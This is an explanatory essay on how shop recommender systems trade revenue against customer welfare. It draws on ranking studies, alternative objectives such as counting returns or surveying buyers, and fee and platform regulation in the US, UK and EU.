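Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, studied 166,039 searches on the travel site Expedia, about 30% of which showed hotels in random order. Cheaper hotels gained more clicks and bookings from a higher position than expensive ones did. Greminger then simulated three rankings, one each to maximise revenue, bookings and consumer welfare. All three beat Expedia's own ranking on all three measures, and the differences between them were limited. Ranking expensive hotels that few people wanted higher would have lost too many bookings to be profitable.

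Two earlier studies of the same data, which modelled people's searches differently, found larger conflicts between revenue and welfare. Greminger argues that the newer model fits the bookings better. But that model leaves out sponsored placements and assumes that the site earns only a percentage of each sale.

Companies may try to reduce the advantage that cheap items have in recommendations. Raut considers it a fault, because a page full of cheap items can make a shop seem low in quality and hide better products from people who would pay for them. The proposed remedies include reserving slots for more expensive items and lowering the scores of items below a certain price. Some customers would welcome the wider choice, but these changes would also weaken a bias that often saves people money.

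### What customers would have to notice

Repeat custom can discipline a shop only if customers realise that they have lost out. A buyer who pays £80 for a kettle worth £70 may never notice. Even if they do, returning it gains them only £10, and they will keep it if packing and posting it is more trouble than that. Returns therefore protect customers from large mistakes better than from small ones. At StubHub, people who had already spent ten days seeing fees revealed late in the purchase then spent as much as people who were new to such fees.

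Customers may also react less to some drawbacks than to others. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, whose browser extensions hid nearly all adverts or replaced the targeted ones. They argue that people are less sensitive to the number of adverts than to monetary prices, which would help explain why so many platforms are free. If shoppers respond similarly, a shop would lose more customers by raising prices than by filling its pages with sponsored products.

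Customers who notice a problem then have to connect it to the shop. When a kettle leaks after a year, most people will blame the manufacturer, not the ranking that put the kettle first. Customers also can't blame the shop for hiding a cheaper kettle if they never knew it sold one.

Customers who do blame the shop need a better one to switch to. Switching means opening another account and perhaps waiting longer for delivery, and the new shop's recommender may maximise the same metric. A competitor with more helpful recommendations attracts customers only if they can tell the difference. Recommendations are hard to judge when customers can't assess the quality of a product, such as a kettle, before buying it.

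### Managers who leave before the cost arrives

A company whose owners care about long-term profit may still use a short-term metric. Linden (2023), in *Optimizing for the wrong thing*, imagines an executive whose bonus and promotion depend on raising advertising revenue in the next quarter. The easiest way is to add more adverts. By the time customers drift away, the executive has moved to another job. Even an executive who stays is unlikely to be blamed, because it is hard to prove that the adverts caused a general decline in customers' satisfaction.

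The misleading ranking in the earlier table earns £3.79 more over a customer's first five visits, so a manager whose bonus depends on those visits would choose it, even though the company would lose £10 per customer in the long run. This is reward hacking by a person, with the bonus as the proxy.

Better tests could expose such decisions, but few companies run them. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) notes that many businesses run experiments for only days or weeks on a limited number of people, which makes small effects hard to detect. In *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about Google's research, Linden concludes that most websites show more adverts than would maximise their long-term profits. The post cites no survey of websites, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, most of these companies could make themselves and their users better off by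 showing fewer adverts, and competition has not forced them to.

### Diverting customers who know about it

Even a patient company with well-informed customers can gain by serving them badly. One way is what economists call search diversion, which means making people search more than they would like. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models a company that directs shoppers to two stores and earns money whenever a shopper visits one. Each shopper has a favourite, but only the company knows which store it is before the first visit. Shoppers do know how often the company sends people to the wrong store first, and they consider this when deciding whether to use the company.

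Suppose the favourite store is worth £10 to a shopper and the other is worth £2. The company earns £1 per visit and has 100 potential users, who differ in how much time and trouble each visit takes them. The table compares sending everyone to their favourite first with sending everyone to the other store first.

| Cost of each visit to the shopper | Shoppers | Visits each, favourite first | Gain each, favourite first | Visits each, diverted | Gain each, diverted |
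|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 20 | 2 | £10 | 2 | £10 |
| £5 | 50 | 1 | £5 | 2 | £2 |
| £8 | 30 | 1 | £2 | 0 | £0 |

The first group visits both stores, whichever comes first. The second group would visit only its favourite store if it could go there first, but it will go through the other store to reach it. The third group stays away if the company diverts people. Diversion raises total visits from 120 to 140, so the company earns £20 more, but shoppers' total gain falls from £510 to £300.

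As the objection predicts, 30 customers in this example punish the company by leaving. The company still profits because the 50 who stay and make a second visit bring in more than it loses. If 50 left and only 30 made a second visit, diversion would lower total visits from 120 to 100, and the company would send people to their favourite store.

A platform's source of income can also change the result. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, find that platforms have weaker incentives to divert consumers if they charge them for access. With a £1 entry fee in the original example, the company would earn £220 by sending people to their favourite store first and £210 by diverting them, because it would also lose the fee from each person who stayed away.

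Diversion is not always bad for shoppers overall. In one version of the 2007 model, diversion pushes stores to lower prices, which can offset some of the wasted time. That model has only one intermediary, so shoppers who dislike being diverted cannot go to a rival.

A shop can similarly exploit trust in its recommendations. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2022) shows that a monopolist may recommend a product to people it does not suit, even when customers know how often this happens. Suppose a running shoe costs the shop £40 and sells for £70. Sixty customers can wear any shoe and value it at £70. Another 40 are picky. The shoe is worth £100 to the 20 it suits and £20 to the 20 it does not, and only the shop can tell them apart.

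If the shop recommends the shoe only to the picky customers it suits, it sells 80 pairs and makes £2,400. It could also recommend the shoe to 12 picky customers it doesn't suit. A picky customer who gets a recommendation then has a 20 in 32 chance of a good match, so the shoe is worth its £70 price to them on average and they still buy it. Profit rises to £2,760. The 20 well-matched customers gain £600 in total, but the 12 badly matched ones lose £600, so picky customers as a group no longer benefit from the shop's advice.

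Free returns would defeat this strategy, because the 12 would send their shoes back. A competitor with accurate recommendations could also win the picky customers, if they believed its recommendations.

### Sellers that compete for a place in the list

Competition between sellers might protect customers even when they have only one marketplace to use, but its effect depends on what the marketplace's recommender rewards. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (Xu, Lee and Tan, 2023) simulates three sellers, each using a pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error to maximise that seller's revenue. In each period, a recommender shows each shopper two of the three products. The paper bases its simulated shoppers on Expedia's data and runs each version of the simulation 50 times, for 3 million periods per run.

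| Average at the end | Recommender maximises revenue | Random display | Recommender maximises shoppers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.38 | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Revenue | 0.258 | 0.216 | 0.117 |
| Shoppers' utility | 0.375 | 0.477 | 0.651 |

With the revenue-maximising recommender, prices settled 43% higher than with a random display and came close to the highest price the simulation allowed (2.59). Once all three sellers charged a high price, a seller that cut its price brought in less revenue for the place it occupied, so the recommender showed it less often and it lost customers, although a price cut normally wins them. The utility-maximising recommender instead showed a seller less often if it raised its price. Utility here is what shoppers gain from a purchase after subtracting the price and the effort of searching. The sellers' algorithms had no instruction to collude in either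 case.

The last column shows that the recommender that served shoppers best brought in less than half as much revenue as the one that maximised revenue. A marketplace that earned a percentage of sales would therefore need customer loyalty to more than double its purchases over time to make up the difference. The simulated shoppers could decline to buy but could not switch to another marketplace, so the simulation does not test whether they would leave.

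Three sellers with almost identical products are also very unlike a real marketplace, and few sellers would wait for millions of rounds of learning. But the result exposes a limit of the experiments that favour personalisation. If a site changes the ranking for only some customers, it cannot measure how sellers would change their prices if everyone saw the new ranking. In a presentation on hotel rankings, Kaye reports that personalisation improves welfare as long as hotels do not adjust their prices. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who studied rankings alongside pricing algorithms, concluded that personalised rankings may not benefit consumers.

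### Groceries, kettles and warranties

The correction should work best where people buy often, can judge the product soon afterwards and have another shop nearby. An online supermarket that recommends fruit which goes mouldy in two days will hear about it within the week, and its customers can easily shop elsewhere. If it measures how many come back, and keeps managers in post long enough to answer for the result, its interests will be fairly close to its customers', and a membership fee should bring them closer still.

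Kettles don't meet these conditions, because people buy them rarely and their faults appear late. A marketplace that sells everything is harder to classify. Its customers may visit every week, so it has many future sales to protect, but a customer who is happy with the other 50 purchases of the year is unlikely to leave over one disappointing kettle. The marketplace can therefore cause its customers many small losses and still keep them, as long as each customer gains enough from their other purchases.

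The £12 warranty in the earlier example is close to the worst case for correction by competition and repeat custom. Its buyers still gain on the order as a whole, so they would be wrong to leave the shop unless another one offered the same kettle without the warranty. Most kettles never fail, so most buyers never make a claim or find out how little the warranty would have paid. A shop could track its customers for ten years, see no fall in repeat custom and reasonably conclude that the warranty was good for business.

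## What could a recommender optimise instead?

Competition and repeat custom do little to help people who buy kettles and warranties, so a shop that wants to serve them well has to change what its recommender maximises. Any replacement will also be a proxy, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that it will almost certainly be hackable. It can still be an improvement if it is harder than checkout value to raise without helping the customer.

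### Subtract what people send back

The simplest change is to count only the money the shop keeps:

kept revenue = P(purchase) × P(customer keeps the item) × price

In the earlier example, half the shoppers who see Kettle A buy it for £30, and 35% of those who see Kettle B pay £80 for it, although it is worth only £70. Suppose 40% of B's buyers return it for a full refund, while all of A's buyers keep theirs. B's expected revenue per display falls from £28 to £16.80, but A's is only £15, so the shop still shows B. It would show A only if more than about 46% of B's buyers returned it.

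The shop also pays for postage and inspection when an item is returned, and sometimes can't resell it as new. Every 100 displays of B lead to 14 returns, so A becomes more profitable once each return costs the shop about £13.

Some retailers already count returns when they test a ranking. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) describes an A/B test in 25 markets that measured revenue per user after returns. The retailer used this measure to evaluate the new ranking, not to order the products. To include returns in the ranking score, a shop has to predict them, because customers send products back days or weeks after the sale.

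A recommender that optimises revenue after refunds can raise it by favouring products that are inconvenient to return, or whose faults appear after the refund period ends. The company can also raise it by making returns more difficult. Hardly anyone returns a £12 warranty, so this objective would leave the warranty offer in the cart.

### Add a weight for consumer surplus

A more direct remedy adds the customer's gain to the score:

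score = expected revenue + λ × expected consumer surplus

The weight λ sets how much the shop values a pound of benefit to the customer compared with a pound of its own revenue.

| | Score for Kettle A | Score for Kettle B | A wins if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring returns | 15 + 10λ | 28 − 3.5λ | 0.96 |
| Counting returns | 15 + 10λ | 16.8 − 2.1λ | 0.15 |

Customers' expected loss from B falls from £3.50 to £2.10 because those who get a refund lose nothing in this example. A shop that ignores returns must value its customers' money almost as highly as its own to choose A, whereas a shop that counts returns needs to value a pound of customer benefit at only about 15p.

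At λ = 1 the price cancels out, because the customer pays it and the shop receives it. The score is then the probability of purchase times what the item is worth, which is the welfare objective that Heymann and colleagues propose.

A shop knows its prices but not what its products are worth to people. Heymann and colleagues try to work this out from sales:

1. The model uses each shopper's browsing history to infer which products they knew about, and may add bestsellers to that list.
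2. It assumes that the shopper chose the product with the biggest gap between what they would pay and its price, with some random error, or bought nothing if no product seemed worth its price.
3. It adjusts its estimates of what people would pay until the purchases it predicts match the recorded ones.

The model can use price differences to estimate shoppers' preferences in money. Suppose two kettles cost £30 each and one sells twice as well as the other. If cutting the less popular one to £23 makes them sell equally well, shoppers value the popular kettle at about £7 more.

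In the simulation described earlier, ranking by welfare instead of revenue lowered the seller's revenue to 4.96 per shopper and raised buyers' average gain to 6.78. Ranking by buyers' gain alone left buyers about as well off but earned the seller less.

But the estimates were far from perfect. Revenue and buyers' gain together came to 11.74 under the welfare ranking, compared with 8.39 for a bestseller list and 21.51 for a system given the simulated shoppers' true preferences. A harder version had 1,000 products, still far fewer than real catalogues, and each shopper had seen about 3% of them. There, the welfare ranking achieved only about a quarter of what was possible with perfect knowledge of preferences.

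The method also misses the loss on Kettle B, because it relies on what people would pay. If B's buyers would have paid up to £85 on average, the model would record a gain of £5 per buyer instead of a loss of £10. Even at λ = 1, B would then score 29.75 against A's 25. A flattering photograph or an assistant's exaggeration would raise the score further by making people willing to pay more. The shop could correct the estimate only with evidence gathered after the purchase, such as repairs, returns and later ratings.

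### Predict the long term from the short term

A shop could instead optimise for what each customer spends over a year or more. It cannot wait a year to judge every change, so it needs a surrogate, a short-term measurement that predicts long-term spending. Bing used sessions per user in this way, and an email score that subtracts the expected cost of unsubscribes works similarly.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that if a change helps a metric in the short run, it rarely harms that metric later. In 95% of 200 tests analysed at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The best available predictor of a long-term metric is often the short-term version of the same metric. The participants also believed that published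 work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting. Bing's bug and Amazon's pop-ups are therefore probably not typical of the thousands of tests that companies run.

The exceptions they listed include changes to content quality, some pricing experiments and what they call "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first but drives players away. When Facebook began sending people only relevant notifications, time on the site fell at first but was higher after a year. When it turned off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, most measures of activity were higher after a month, but activity was lower after two years.

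Short-term revenue may also be a poor guide to long-term revenue where a platform can earn more now by giving up engagement, and infrequent purchases such as travel bookings need other signals. A shop that sells kettles may have both problems. The workshop was about predicting what companies want, and the Netflix result does not show that subscribers were better off after either two weeks or two months.

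A retail case comes from researchers at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, built a search ranking that aims to raise each user's total spending over four days. Existing models supply 17 predictions about every item, such as the chance of a click or of a purchase above a certain value. The new system turns them into a single score:

1. One model blends the 17 predictions, with weights that depend on the user and the search.
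2. The system averages the blended score over all the items a user saw in a day and adjusts for how many there were.
3. A second model estimates how much more the user would spend over the four days if that average were 5% higher.
4. Training changes the weights to make the estimated increase as large as possible.

The system estimates how much a higher score increases spending because a score can predict spending without causing it, just as attributed sales include purchases that customers would have made anyway. When Zhang and colleagues trained the weights only to predict high spending, a 5% higher score raised spending by an estimated 2.2%, compared with 5.3% under the full method.

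The researchers then ran a 41-day A/B test in a large shopping search engine, with the learned score in one group's ranking formula and a conventional estimate of sales value in the other's. The learned score raised sales value and clicks by 0.36% each and purchases by 0.12%. It put the most weight on clicks, and that weight was greater when the target covered four days instead of one, which the researchers interpret as encouraging people to explore.

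The target was still money, though, and four days is too short to observe most product faults or customer departures. The test is evidence that a company can improve on a simple estimate of checkout value by looking slightly further ahead, but it does not show whether the extra purchases were good for customers.

Surrogates have technical weaknesses as well. People with more free time may shop more both this week and next year, so records of ordinary behaviour can make this week's clicks seem to cause next year's sales. Sigerson and colleagues prefer to learn surrogates from long experiments, but few companies have run enough of them. Comparisons across experiments can also mislead, because a group that happens to contain keener shoppers will click more now and spend more later even if the change being tested did nothing.

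A surrogate may also stop working once a company targets it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. The platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity without the benefits that used to go with it.

Optimising directly for repeat visits avoids part of this problem. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a Pinterest system that links saved items to users' later visits. The system increased active users by 0.1%. But *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier work suggesting that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. In a shop, a recommender that maximised repeat purchases could learn to favour cheap printers with expensive ink cartridges.

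### Ask customers

A shop can learn some of what it needs to know before the sale. If a shopper types "kettle under £50", the shop can treat the limit as a rule and leave more expensive kettles off the page. But it has to ask the shopper after the sale to find out whether the product turned out well.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven major platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts or videos. A typical question is whether a post was worth the user's time. Platforms such as YouTube survey a small random sample of users, predict everyone else's answers with a model, and use those predictions in the ranking. Random sampling helps because a small share of users produces most clicks and comments.

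These predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in those answers. They can still be useful across millions of users. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

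Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) argues that models trained only on signals such as watch time miss people's true interests, and describes adding users' own judgements of how well videos match those interests. In *Retentive Relevance*, also from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues ask users whether they intend to return to the platform for similar content. This question measures the company's goal more than the user's, since someone might answer yes about videos they wish they could stop watching.

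A shop might do better to ask customers whether they would buy the product again at the same price. Suppose 90% of A's buyers say yes after three months, but only 45% of B's do. Multiplying expected checkout value by that share gives £13.50 for A and £12.60 for B, so the shop shows A. The wait matters because, as in the experiment with hindsight ratings, customers judge better once they know how a purchase turned out. Even then, some of B's buyers will say yes without realising that they overpaid.

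Survey answers depend on the wording. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and considered "worth your time" a low bar. YouTube used a scale that continued past "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A shop that wanted to keep selling expensive kettles could ask buyers whether they liked their kettle rather than whether it was worth the price. It could also ask on the day of delivery, or leave out everyone who had returned the kettle. Sellers might offer vouchers for good ratings.

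A general question about satisfaction with the shop would be harder to slant towards one product, but the answers change too little when the ranking changes. When Facebook made a major switch to ranking posts by meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. Few shops have enough customers to detect such a small difference in a test.

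### Combine objectives or set limits

A ranking can include several of these measures at once. Uber Eats tested this approach in June 2019. *A Better Way to Make the Recommendations That Power Popular Platforms* (Blumberg, 2024) describes the project, and *Recommending for a Three-Sided Food Delivery Marketplace* gives the method and results. The old system ranked restaurants by the probability that a customer would order from them. The researchers worried that this favoured popular restaurants, which could become overloaded, and dishes that looked better than they tasted.

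They stated the new goal as a maximum with limits. The system should produce as many orders as possible, while keeping total basket value, repeat custom and exposure for new restaurants above chosen fractions of their highest possible levels. Solving that problem exactly for millions of customers would take too much computing power, so they used a weighted score:

score = P(order) × (1 + λ₁ × basket value + λ₂ × P(customer orders again)) + λ₃ × uncertainty

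Assuming the customer orders now, the system predicts the basket value and the probability of another order within 14 days. The last term increases with uncertainty, which is high for restaurants that few people have seen, so it gives new restaurants a chance.

Two invented restaurants show how the weights matter. A sushi bar has a 5% chance of an order worth £40, and 50% of its customers order again. A noodle shop has an 8% chance of an order worth £20, and 60% of its customers order again. Neither restaurant is new, so the example leaves out the last term.

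| λ₁ (basket value) | λ₂ (repeat orders) | Sushi bar | Noodle shop | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.160 | Noodle shop |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.400 | Sushi bar |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.525 | 0.544 | Noodle shop |

Uber Eats chose its weights by comparing possible rankings with records of sessions that showed restaurants in random order. It then ran a 28-day experiment on 2% of its customers worldwide. The full system, which also rearranged the groups of restaurants on the home page, raised the share of visits that led to an order by 0.5%, average basket value by 0.5% and repeat custom by 0.7%. New restaurants received more than twice as many orders. The company adopted the system for its home page.

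The researchers also tried making λ₁ so large that basket value dominated the score. Customers then used the search page 2.1% more, which suggests that they found the recommendations less useful. Retention of new customers fell by 2.7%, and the researchers suggest that these customers saw expensive restaurants and concluded that they could not afford the service. This is unusually direct evidence from a real marketplace that pursuing checkout value too hard can damage both the customer's experience and the business.

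One advantage of a limit over a weight is that extra revenue cannot compensate for breaking it. For instance, a shop could rank by checkout value but exclude any product with a negative expected consumer surplus. That would remove Kettle B, but it would not help shoppers who see Kettle C, which costs £80 and is worth £85. C meets the limit and brings in £20 per display against A's £15, although A gives customers eight times as much surplus per display. The shop would need to give consumer surplus a weight of more than about 0.57 to rank A first.

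Managers can easily adjust weights and limits. A team that misses its revenue target can raise λ₁ a little each quarter without any single change looking serious. The system can also neglect anything the formula leaves out. Uber Eats included repeat orders but no direct measure of whether customers enjoyed their food.

### Let customers change the ranking

A shop can also give part of the decision to the customer. Many shops already let customers sort by price, filter by brand or set a maximum price. Media platforms have buttons for hiding a post or asking for fewer like it. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025), the preferences people express through such controls are the most accurate data on long-term value on many platforms.

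Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, no more than a few percent of users adjust the ranking with the controls provided, apart from choosing whom to follow. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making the controls more prominent. Defaults matter even more. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

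A few people's choices can still improve the ranking for others. Facebook used actions such as clicking the "X" in the corner of a post to train a model that predicted what people would dislike. Answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common.

Users can abuse these controls by reporting or blocking content to harm a rival, so some platforms limit how much any signal from them can count. A marketplace would face the same risk if sellers hid each other's products. The company can also hide a control in a menu or reset it at each visit. Sellers can game sorting by price too, for example by listing a kettle at £20 to reach the top of the list and then adding a £10 fee at checkout.

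### Rules that change what is profitable

StubHub made more money by showing fees late, and a company that shows full prices from the start looks more expensive than competitors that don't. A law that makes every seller show full prices from the start can remove the advantage of late fees.

In the United States, the FTC's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees took effect in May 2025. It covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. Sellers must include mandatory fees in the price they advertise and show that total more prominently than other prices, though they may leave out taxes and shipping. A ticket marketplace can therefore no longer lawfully adopt the design that won StubHub's test. The rule does not limit the size of the fees.

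British law is broader. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required traders in general to include unavoidable charges in the price they show when inviting people to buy. If a trader cannot calculate a charge in advance, it must explain how it will calculate that charge. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

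Fee rules also stop fees revealed late in checkout from distorting a recommender's training data. But they apply only to charges that customers cannot avoid, so an optional £12 warranty remains as profitable as before. A company could also turn a mandatory fee into an optional extra that most people feel they need.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the interface and the ranking more directly. Three of its provisions bear on recommenders:

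- Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.
- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why, and how users can change them.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

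The law applies to marketplaces, but a shop that sells only its own stock is generally not an online platform under it. Most small companies are also exempt from Articles 25 and 27. Article 25 does not apply to practices that the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so much of the manipulation of shoppers falls under that directive instead.

Article 27 may help outsiders see whether profit affects a ranking, but a company can comply with a general description that does not reveal the weights. Under Article 38, customers can refuse a ranking that uses their personal history to find the products they are most likely to overrate. They still may not avoid the kettle problem, because a shop can estimate how often the average visitor buys each kettle, multiply by the price and put B first without profiling anyone. Few people may use the alternative anyway. Cunningham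 and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% to 10% of Twitter's users had opted out of its ranked feed.

The European Commission has planned another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with manipulative and addictive design, unfair personalisation and related practices in consumer markets. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and, in its 2026 work programme, scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text before any new duties could apply to shops.
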